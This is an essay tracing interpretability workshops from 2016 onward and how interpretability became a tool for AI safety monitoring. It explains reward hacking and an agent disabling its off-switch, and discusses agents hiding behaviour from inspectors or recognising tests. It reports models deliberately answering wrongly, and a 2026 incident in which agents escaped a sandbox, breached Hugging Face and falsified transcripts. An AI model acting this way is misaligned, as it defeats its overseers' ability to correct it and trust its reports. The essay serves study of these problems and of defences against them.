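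Lipton's paper, one of the three from the reliability workshop, dealt with agents that learn by trial and error and gradually forget their past disasters. As an agent improves, its recent experience contains fewer disasters, and eventually it makes the same mistake again. Lipton and his co-authors added a second model, which estimates how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. Lipton, the best-known critic of loose talk about interpretability, was also in touch with safety researchers and commented on a draft of Krakovna's report, but he took his own paper to the reliability workshop rather than the interpretability one.

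A year later, Krakovna's impression was that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". The symposium's debate supported the first claim. For the second, she pointed to the Aligned AI workshop, which she called a more long-term version of the reliability workshop, and to work at the main conference. The main conference work included papers on training agents with people's judgements of short clips of behaviour and on keeping groups of agents from learning to avoid interruption.

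She wanted long-term safety to succeed, and she was reporting impressions rather than measurements. The papers she thought were winning acceptance for long-term safety were mostly about objectives and control, and they had reached the main track without help from the interpretability meetings.

### Overlap or strategy?

The reliability workshop gives some idea of how people concerned about AI safety could deliberately use a conference. Staff of an organisation devoted to long-term AI safety helped propose it, worked with academics who had related technical interests, and chose a theme broad enough for both groups. None of the interpretability workshops had an organiser from such an organisation. Weller joined WHI in its second year, after his three co-organisers had run the first workshop.

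Safety researchers also faced few barriers to taking part. The Long Beach call for papers, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed safe AI as a topic and set a length of only two to four pages, and decisions were originally due three days after the deadline. A small group that wanted a presence at NIPS could have sent several papers. Perhaps few safety researchers were working on interpretability yet, or those who wanted an audience preferred a workshop of their own.

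The count for 2016 is evidence of little more than an overlap of people between the workshops and AI safety. Krakovna had done her doctoral research on interpretable models with Doshi-Velez, a leading figure in the subject, and the workshops were the natural places to present it. Weller and Liang had broad interests and organised many things.

Krakovna, who by then worked at DeepMind, instead used her Long Beach talk to argue that interpretability could help with long-term safety. This was a deliberate attempt to interest the field, but it came from one person, at the last of the four meetings. In her report on the conference, she told readers who wanted to apply "the interpretability hammer to the safety nail" that the Future of Life Institute had just announced a new grant programme.

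## What did safety researchers want from interpretability?

According to Krakovna's summary of her Long Beach talk, understanding a system helps people judge whether its safe behaviour will carry over to new situations and look for the cause when it does something unsafe. Her examples were about agents, which act in an environment instead of only making predictions. Several of the examples involve reward hacking and the off-switch problem, which safety researchers already knew well.

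### Reward hacking and the off-switch problem

Designers often train an agent by writing a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and adjusting the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Reward hacking is scoring well in a way that defeats the formula's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more of them. If its designers reward it for using bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The paper also cites a real case, in which a genetic algorithm tasked with designing a circuit that keeps time produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

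The off-switch problem is that an agent can usually collect more reward if nobody turns it off. In a made-up example, a cleaning robot earns 1 for each mess it cleans and would clean 100 today if left on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as cleaning one mess, its expected reward is 99. A formula that counts only messes is therefore enough to make the robot disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct.

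One possible fix is to reward the robot when someone switches it off. With a reward of p, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 0.1p. A reward of 80 is too small, because the total is 98, still less than 99. With a reward of 120, the robot would do best to switch itself off at once. Only rewards between 90 and 100 work, and that range changes whenever the robot's prospects change. The Future of Life Institute's January 2017 survey, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, lists the general problem under "utility indifference". Researchers were still looking for a way to write an agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to it.

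### What Krakovna hoped to find inside an agent

Suppose a company thinks it has built an agent that is indifferent to its off-switch. Watching the agent for a month would only show how it behaves in the situations that came up. Krakovna suggested checking whether the agent has representations of an off-switch, meaning patterns in its network's internal activity that correspond to one, and whether it uses them in its decisions.

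Both checks are necessary. A cleaning robot may represent the switch simply because it has to steer around it, so finding the pattern proves little. To test whether the pattern affects decisions, engineers could suppress it and see what changes. They would have good reason to worry if the robot always took a long route to avoid people standing near the switch, but took the short one once the pattern was suppressed. Finding no such pattern would be less informative, since the engineers might have missed it.

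Krakovna also wanted to find representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck". Such states matter for two problems that Amodei and colleagues describe. One is side effects, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. The other is safe exploration, since a robot experimenting with mopping shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Penalising a robot for any change from the starting state would discourage side effects, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. Penalising changes that nobody can undo would be closer to what people want. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a test of this from AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of simulated tests, in which an agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly.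 For example, an agent that can push a box but not pull it can never get the box out of a corner. An agent might pass the test because it has learned to recognise irreversible changes in general or because it has memorised a safe route. It would behave the same way in the test in both cases, and Krakovna's proposal was a way to tell which it had learned.

Her talk also covered methods that explain single decisions, such as LIME. Engineers could use them to check whether a decision depended on features specific to the training environment, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data, which would suggest that the agent might behave differently elsewhere. They could also check whether a decision depended on signs that a dangerous state was near. They would need to interpret that result carefully, because responding to danger can be appropriate, as when a robot slows down because it has reached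 the top of a staircase.

Krakovna then asked how an agent that could explain its actions in words would explain reward hacking, or going out of its way to disable its off-switch. She left the question open. Lipton's warning about plausible but untrue explanations applies to any answer the agent might give.

One large obstacle, in her view, was that research on neural network representations had concentrated on visualisation, such as the pictures full of dog faces that Google's engineers made, while many concepts that matter for safety are hard to visualise. Visualising a unit that responds to dogs produces something that looks like a dog. But a broken vase, a deleted file and a robot wedged in a doorway have nothing visible in common, so it is hard to imagine what picture would show that a unit responds to all three.

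### A definition based on safety

Krakovna thought that safety could also help interpretability research. She saw from the symposium's debate that the field was still trying to work out what interpretability was and whether anyone needed it, and she suggested that safety could ground these questions. People want to understand AI systems partly because the systems make mistakes, and understanding would matter less if they were completely robust. She concluded that, from a safety perspective, interpretability can be defined as the kind of understanding that helps people ensure their systems are safe.

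Krakovna's definition partly answers Lipton's charge that the word had no agreed meaning, because it makes claims of interpretability testable. Suppose investigators examine 100 agents, 20 of which would disable their off-switch in some situation (the numbers are again invented). The investigators identify 8 of the 20 without a method for looking inside the agents, and 14 with one, without raising more false alarms. By this definition, the method gave them the right kind of understanding, whereas one that produced attractive pictures but left the number at 8 would not have. Doshi-Velez and Kim had similarly proposed testing explanations on the task they are meant to help with.

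Somebody has to decide which agents count as unsafe. This is easy when the test is whether an agent disables its off-switch, but much harder when the test is whether it causes harmful side effects. Amodei and colleagues note that a measure of change to the environment could treat a spinning fan as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers describe the room. They define an accident broadly, as a system built for some purpose producing "harmful and unexpected results", and leave readers to judge what is harmful.

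The definition moves much of the vagueness into the word "safe". This is still progress, because people can break safety down into particular failures and test for each one. However, a list of failures leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. A score based on known failures would not credit Caruana's graphs for revealing unexpected patterns in the pneumonia data, and nobody can calculate a score based on unknown failures.

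The word "understanding" in Krakovna's definition causes a different difficulty, because it covers knowledge gained without looking inside a system. If a trial shows that a robot breaks something once in 10,000 hours, that knowledge helps people keep it safe. LeCun could therefore have accepted the definition and still recommended trials. The definition also makes it trivially true that interpretability helps with safety, so the useful question is whether a particular method qualifies. And it excludes the Barcelona organisers' aim of learning what drives crime from a model that predicts it, which has little to do with the model's mistakes. Krakovna offered the definition only for people concerned with safety, and it helps them rule out methods that merely look informative.

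### Transparency in the safety agendas

Other safety researchers had already written about transparency, mostly as a way for people to supervise an agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses it in a proposal for preventing side effects. An outside observer would try to infer an agent's goal from its actions, and training would reward the agent when the observer succeeded. If a robot smashed vases on its way to moving a box, the observer would find it harder to tell that its goal was to move the box, so training would discourage the smashing. Amodei and colleagues call this "goal transparency". It makes the agent's behaviour easier to interpret, whereas Krakovna wanted to interpret the agent's internal representations.

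Amodei and colleagues returned to transparency when they discussed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an agent when people have too little time to check everything it does. The agent might see its true reward, such as the result of a detailed inspection of the office, on only a few occasions. The rest of the time it would have to rely on signs that were easier to observe, such as whether the user seemed happy. Sweeping a mess under the rug would make the user happy without improving the inspection result, which would make the user's mood a worse guide to the true reward. The researchers therefore thought this arrangement might give an agent an incentive to be open about what it was doing.

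They were less confident about catching an agent that hides its behaviour. One suggestion was to plant a deliberate weakness in the system, such as an easy way to tamper with the reward, and stop the agent if it exploited it. They warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the more general worry that a misaligned model might pass every behavioural test and still pursue the wrong goal. Looking inside the model is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving while someone is watching.

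MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda dealt with this more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of its questions was how to train a system to act in ways that help a human overseer assess its performance accurately. This is hardest when the system is highly capable, because it might manipulate or get around its supervisors. MIRI also wanted to know what sort of guarantee would justify an overseer's confidence in such an assessment.

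The Future of Life Institute's survey drew heavily on both agendas. Richard Mallah wrote it as material for a conference on beneficial AI, and Krakovna was among those who gave him feedback. According to the survey, transparency or interpretability can "to a degree" help people understand what an agent is doing, why, and what alternatives it has considered. Anyone at the four meetings would have been familiar with the methods it lists, which include rule lists, pictures of what neural networks have learned, measures of each input's influence, and local approximations like LIME's.

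The survey also raised problems with supervising an agent over time. An agent makes too many decisions for anyone to read an explanation of each, so it might report in more detail when a situation is risky or uncertain. Investigators would need protected records, like those in an aircraft's flight recorder. Someone might also learn to game the explanations. But monitoring takes up less than two of the survey's 36 pages of main text, and the survey maps a huge number of other topics around it, so interpretability was one interest among many.

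Amodei gave a reason for safety researchers to do more of this work themselves. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of an interview that July, he said he would like to see more research on transparency. The blogger asked why industry wouldn't do it anyway, since companies also want systems that behave as intended. Amodei replied that people tend to invest too little in transparency and safety because the work has some short-term benefits but larger long-term ones. He also thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, which would keep it grounded in experiments.

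Krakovna's talk was more specific than these agendas about what to look for inside a network, but the agendas put more emphasis on the possibility that the agent would interfere with anyone inspecting it.

### Reading models' internal states in 2025 and 2026

Safety researchers now worry most about large language models, often working as agents, rather than cleaning robots. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, still listed monitoring and auditing models for unsafe thinking among the open problems. Since then, several studies have come close to what Krakovna described.

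Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to explain a suspicious behavior in which it gave wrong answers to questions it could answer. The model first answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

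A language model uses attention to move information between words. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the word it is processing and a list called a key for each earlier word. The larger the product of the query and a key, the more information flows from that earlier word. Goel and colleagues found a pattern in the keys associated with harmful intent and a pattern in the queries associated with refusal. Together, these patterns lowered the attention scores for the correct answer, so the parts of the network that normally pick up that answer did not.

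They then suppressed the single refusal pattern, and accuracy rose to 93%, from about 62 correct answers to about 120. This is the kind of evidence needed in Krakovna's off-switch example, because it shows that the model used the representation in its decisions. However, the case was small and artificial, the model was already old, and the researchers asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

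A method from May 2026 has already contributed to a safety assessment of a model before its release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first copy receives a list of numbers h from inside the model under study and describes it in words. The second receives only that description and produces an estimate of the numbers, ĥ. Training minimizes the difference between h and ĥ, so the description has to carry as much of the information in h as it can.

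Anthropic's researchers used these descriptions in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases where the model apparently classified the situation as a test but did not mention it. Such cases matter because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The researchers checked the findings with other methods. They also tried the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

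The descriptions also avoid the obstacle that Krakovna saw in visualisation, since "this looks like a test" is easy to put into words and almost impossible to draw. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report progress on a similar method that needs less computation. It uses a single table of numbers for each layer to convert the layer's activity into the concepts it represents, and their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But the training of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the numbers, and does not directly reward true ones. A fluent description may therefore contain details that are wrong, a danger Lipton would recognise, so the independent checks are important.

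### Detecting reward hacking from the inside

Krakovna wondered how an agent would explain its own reward hacking. It now seems possible to detect some reward hacking without asking the agent. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied three of the most capable open models on three common tests for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and the test.

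To find an internal sign of it, they used simple made-up examples of computer code, some with cheating and some without. They recorded the model's activity on each and calculated

v = average activity with cheating − average activity without it

A monitor can then multiply the model's current activity h by v, number by number, add up the results, and treat a high total as a warning. A real model's activity consists of thousands of numbers, but suppose there are just two, which average (3, 1) with cheating and (1, 1) without. Then v is (2, 0). Activity of (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and activity of (1.2, 5) scores 2.4, so the first looks more like cheating. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same with and without cheating.

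This takes very little computing, whereas having another language model read everything an agent writes is slow and expensive. According to Goodfire, its monitors also caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and worked on material very different from the training examples. To check what the pattern meant, the researchers looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is an example of cheating code, so the pattern seems to stand for something more general.

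A run counted towards the headline 96% may not involve anything as dramatic as sabotage, because Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising a test, reasoning about its hidden checks, and copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently. The word "know" in the title is also too strong, since a pattern that accompanies cheating doesn't establish knowledge. This hardly matters for a monitor, as long as the pattern continues to accompany cheating.

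### Anthropic's change of priorities

None of these studies explains a whole model, and the largest laboratories have been moving away from that goal. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

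This is partly because the full account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also thinks safety work needs interpretability now. Models do more and more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during such incidents, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

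Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. Adding a pattern to the model's activity, or subtracting it, had worked better than more complex methods.

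Krakovna's questions from 2017 suit this approach because none of them requires a complete explanation. Engineers can investigate whether an agent uses a representation of its off-switch without knowing how it parses a sentence. Both teams now judge their work largely by whether it helps with safety, the standard she proposed. Like her definition, this approach can miss problems that nobody thought to monitor. A monitor trained on examples of cheating detects cheating, but a complete explanation might have revealed a different problem.

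Some researchers think a complete explanation is closer than these teams assume. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same units. When researchers first studied a well-known image model, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with a few ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of that layer's units are easy to interpret. He also claims that people can now understand most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if people understood each unit, they would still need to explain what billions of them do together.

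Much safety work still proceeds without any of these tools, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report for "interpretability" and "activation" and found neither. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had none either.

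Henry sees this as a reason to read models' internal activity, which an agent can't edit as easily as a transcript. But OpenAI also wrote in its report on the breach that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

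## Did later safety work on interpretability grow out of these meetings?

Several tools that researchers now use to read models' internal states come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, named the field in 2020. He and his colleagues knew some of the organizers of the 2016 and 2017 meetings and cited their research, but their own work had a different starting point, and many of the researchers who joined them stayed away from conferences for years.

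### The Workshop on Human Interpretability after 2017

WHI continued with mostly the same organisers. Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018) edited the Stockholm papers as *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. One paper tested whether people trust a model more when they know its stated accuracy. Another was titled "Interpretable to Whom?", a question Weller had raised in Sydney the year before. The invited speakers included Rudin and Martin Wattenberg, a Google researcher known for visualising data.

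The fifth edition took place on 17 July 2020. Its seven organisers included Kim, Varshney, Weller and Dhurandhar, whose definition of interpretability had appeared in one of the Sydney papers. In its notice, ICML repeated the 2016 organisers' sentence about "a very exciting time" almost word for word. It added that interpretability connects machine learning with research on reasoning and planning, but did not mention safety.

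This line of research became part of explainable AI, the broad field of explaining models' outputs to people. LIME and SHAP are among its standard tools, and most of its papers are about models already in use, such as those used to read scans or assess loans.

### From dog faces to circuits

Olah came to the subject by another route. According to *Interpretability and Safety*, MIT CSAIL's notice for a talk he gave, he dropped out of university, did deep learning research on his own, then spent five years at Google Brain working on interpretability and safety. In 2015 he, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka published the pictures full of dog faces that Lipton discussed in New York in 2016.

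The technique behind those pictures developed into feature visualisation. The computer keeps the network's weights fixed, unlike in training, and adjusts an image instead. It starts with random pixels and changes them step by step to make one unit in the network more active. If the final image is covered in curves, the unit probably responds to curves.

Much of this research appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped found in 2017. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined feature visualisation with feature attribution. For the answer "Labrador retriever", its displays could show how much the network's detector for floppy ears had contributed, and which earlier detectors had contributed to the floppy-ear detector, whereas a saliency map would highlight the pixels behind the answer.

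Olah moved to OpenAI in October 2018 to start an interpretability team. The team's research led to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which claimed that the basic parts of a neural network are features, often single units that respond to something meaningful; that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The researchers called all three claims speculative and described their evidence for the last as anecdotal.

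A circuit is a small part of a network, consisting of some features and the weights between them. One of their examples is a unit in an image classifier that detects cars. It looks for wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

car = max(0, wheels below + windows above − wheels above − windows below − 1)

where each term is 1 if the earlier unit finds that object in that place and 0 if it doesn't. An upright car scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so it scores 0. An upside-down car gives −3, which the formula turns into 0. Anyone who has understood the circuit can predict what an edit will do. Deleting the final −1, for example, would make the unit respond to bicycles as well.

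Most of a network is harder to understand than this. In the next layer, the same classifier spreads its information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. This probably saves units, and it does little harm because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. But it makes the weights ambiguous, because if a unit with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight may represent 25 different connections. Researchers later developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate such mixtures.

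*Zoom In* also proposed a different way to judge interpretability research. Olah and his colleagues wrote that some people wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. They preferred to treat a network as a biologist treats an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. By that standard, an account of the car detector is good if it correctly predicts the effects of edits, even if it never helps a user. This was a real change of aim from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had defined interpretability by what people can understand.

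### Whom the circuits researchers cited

Neither Olah nor any of his co-authors on these two articles is among the organisers or listed speakers of the four meetings. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the index for the Long Beach meeting, includes one paper on visualisation and intuition but nothing from *Distill*. One of Olah's colleagues may still have attended or helped with a paper on another subject.

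The reference lists are better evidence of contact. This table counts the cited works that each person wrote or co-wrote.

| Person | Part in the four meetings | *Building Blocks* (39 references) | *Zoom In* (44 references) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Yosinski | Co-organised Long Beach | 3 | 5 |
| Bolei Zhou | Panellist in Long Beach | 2 | 2 |
| Been Kim | Co-organised New York, Barcelona and Sydney | 2 | 1 |
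| Pieter-Jan Kindermans | Paper in Barcelona | 2 | 1 |
| Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang | Invited speakers in Sydney and New York | 1 (joint) | 0 |
| Saleema Amershi and Patrice Simard | Speaker in Barcelona; co-organiser in Long Beach | 1 (joint) | 0 |
| Caruana, Doshi-Velez, Lipton, Lundberg, Ribeiro | Speakers or authors | 0 | 0 |

The circuits researchers cited people from these meetings who had looked inside networks, but not those who had defined interpretability, defended transparent models or explained models from the outside. *Zoom In* quotes the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying of interpretability that "I don't think we even have the right definitions". Lipton had made that complaint at length four years earlier, but the essay doesn't cite him.

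Yosinski is the strongest personal link. In 2015 he published tools for visualising what a network's units respond to, and he later gave detailed comments on a draft of *Building Blocks*. *Zoom In* also thanks him, and its claim that different networks learn similar features draws on a study he co-wrote, which found that separately trained networks develop some closely matching units. But that study appeared at a different NIPS workshop in 2015, two years before the Long Beach symposium. Yosinski influenced the circuits researchers through his papers, most of which he would have written even if he had not organised a symposium.

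Kim's connection is more suggestive, because she and Olah both worked at Google Brain for at least a year. In late 2017 she and several colleagues published TCAV, a method that finds a direction in a network's activity corresponding to a concept, such as stripes, and measures how much that concept affects a prediction. *Building Blocks* describes TCAV as similar research done at the same time. Olah had begun combining visualisation with attribution in early 2017, building on Mordvintsev's 2015 demonstrations, so neither project looks like the source of the other. Kim and Olah may well have discussed their ideas at work, but a list of references wouldn't show that.

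A Barcelona paper may have had a more specific influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted. The earliest sceptical paper they cite is the Barcelona paper in which Kindermans and colleagues compared a neural network to sensors on a pregnant woman. They also cite the sanity checks that Kim and others published in 2018. Both *Distill* articles cite the follow-up to the Barcelona paper, so Olah knew the argument. It gave him a reason to look for something better than saliency maps, but no guidance on what that should be.

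AI safety work also influenced interpretability research. When Doshi-Velez and Kim listed reasons for wanting interpretability, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah co-wrote in 2016.

### Olah's case for safety

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who writes as evhub, gave the fullest early account of Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). It lists four ways understanding a network could make advanced AI safer. Olah replied that it described his views fairly accurately.

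The most important aim was to catch problems before anyone uses a system. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then looked inside the network to work out what had changed, without seeing examples of its mistakes. Caruana had argued for transparent models on similar grounds, but Olah's argument also had to allow for the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system might try to deceive the people inspecting it, which would make the argument much weaker.

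Another benefit was that engineers could design systems deliberately. Olah compared the field to people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood. They might not worry about building a bigger one, but after watching someone analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done so.

Engineers could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer. *Building Blocks* had already proposed this and pointed out the risk that a model rewarded in training for looking right to its inspectors may learn to fool them.

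The last idea was to use a model as a microscope. People would train it to predict something, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. The Barcelona organisers had hoped to use models in much the same way to learn what drives crime. They wanted better science and policy, whereas Olah saw the approach as a way to benefit from a powerful system without giving it control.

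The safety researcher Daniel Filan shared these aims but doubted that the method could achieve them. In a review of the post about a year later, he wrote that the circuits research had required people to inspect weights and units by hand, and that he did not expect this to work for much larger models.

In comments under the post, Olah attributed what was new in the ideas to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". He meant separate from the people who worked on long-term safety, which suggests that mechanistic interpretability didn't begin simply as a safety project either. He added that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism, and that he had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, or since about 2013, three years before the first WHI.

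He did discuss safety with others while he was at Google Brain. *Building Blocks* thanks six people, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. None of the six was an organiser or listed speaker at any of the four meetings. The article came out three months after the Long Beach symposium. It praises a workshop at the same conference as a promising venue, but that workshop was about disentangling, or training networks to keep different features separate.

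### The split over language models

Olah and several colleagues later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from studying image models to language models. One of their best-known discoveries was the induction head, a part of the network that helps continue patterns. After the sequence ABABA, it detects that B followed an earlier A and makes B more likely to come next.

Other researchers, in natural language processing (NLP), had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016, and they started their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both came from this community, many of the newcomers entered the field from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 the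 newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems.

NLP researchers often did not know this community existed. When its papers began to appear at conferences, they complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. One joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing, which NLP researchers had used for years, means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information it contains.

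The word "mechanistic" became less precise as the field grew. In the strictest sense Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, it applies only to research that identifies which internal parts of a network cause its output. Others use it for any study of a model's internals, for anything the new community produces, or for interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, a prominent member of that community, once called a technique mechanistic but not the paper he credited with introducing it. Researchers in the field have also gone back to using gradients for feature attribution, although Olah chose the name to distinguish his research from such methods.

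In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead try to distinguish mechanistic interpretability by its aims, which they think stand out for the ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and the strong motivation to make AI safe. This motivation also attracted funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. They count the Future of Life Institute among the funders.

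This history is about a split between safety researchers and people who study language, so it is only indirect evidence about WHI. It does show that older, related research existed in more than one field, and that mechanistic interpretability researchers overlooked most of it.

### Descent, shared atmosphere or separate origins

There is little sign that the founders of mechanistic interpretability attended the four meetings, cited their papers or adopted their methods, as one would expect if the field had descended directly from them. The dates also count against direct descent. Olah had been working on the problem since about 2013, the dog-face pictures and Yosinski's early visualisations date from 2015, and *Concrete Problems* came out in the month of the first WHI. All of these would have existed without the four meetings.

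The meetings also don't seem to have given safety researchers a way into the main conferences. If they had, it would be hard to explain the long period of blogs and private workshops. The call for papers for the 2017 Long Beach meeting invited work on safe AI, but the workshop described in its announcement as the first academic one on mechanistic interpretability did not take place until 2024. In 2019, Olah presented the ideas behind *Zoom In* in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation, and in informal talks to machine learning and neuroscience groups.

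It is easier to defend the claim that the two groups shared concerns and contacts. Both worried that accurate networks might have learned the wrong thing, and both came to distrust saliency maps. Some of them worked in the same building or read one another's drafts. But this explanation would fit almost any two groups who studied neural networks in 2017. The dispute over saliency maps is the only case where a paper from the meetings addressed a problem that Olah was responding to when he later named his field.

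The evidence best fits separate origins with some borrowing between neighbouring groups, but it doesn't rule out a less direct effect. The meetings may have made interpretability a respectable subject for a doctorate, and some of the students who chose it may later have moved into safety. Krakovna was already writing her thesis when the first WHI took place, so she isn't an example. Testing this properly would require asking people who entered the field between 2018 and 2022 what drew them to it.

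### How far the communities have met since 2024

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), the announcement on a safety forum, called it a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy. One might have expected safety researchers in 2016 to use a workshop in roughly this way, as a sign of legitimacy. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers, slightly more than the four earlier meetings combined.

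Its seven organisers came from universities, Google DeepMind and an independent research group. They included Nanda and Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They wrote that much of the research still took place in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia using slightly different notation and terms. They put Saphra on the panel, and Olah spoke by video. David Bau gave the opening talk. Soon after the Long Beach debate, he had argued against relying on tests, but the debate can't have started his interest in the insides of networks, because he had already published a method for matching a network's units to the objects they detect.

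People from WHI also began to appear at such events. Wattenberg gave the opening keynote at a regional meeting, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, according to NEMI (2024). In December 2025, NeurIPS hosted a second large workshop on the subject, which more than 600 people attended, according to ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The twelve organisers included Wattenberg; Julius Adebayo, who had developed the sanity checks for saliency maps with Kim and others; and Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's co-author.

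The two lines mixed most clearly at an ICML workshop in July 2025 on actionable interpretability, or how to turn findings about models into practical improvements. ICML's schedule shows that Kim gave the first invited talk, on what language models could teach people. A talk later that morning was about using a model's internal activity to detect high-stakes conversations, which is much closer to the monitors that safety researchers want. The poster list of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) is similarly mixed. Patrick Knab and Sascha Marton, who surveyed the many versions of LIME that year, presented an image classifier that bases its answers on recognisable concepts. In the same session, Wiegreffe and others presented a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.

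Both series continued in 2026. The mechanistic workshop returned to ICML, held in Seoul in July, as its organisers had announced in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). They planned the programme around the debate over whether to pursue ambitious explanations of whole networks or the more pragmatic approach adopted by Google DeepMind's team and later by Anthropic's. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) took place on 9 October in San Francisco, at a conference on language models.

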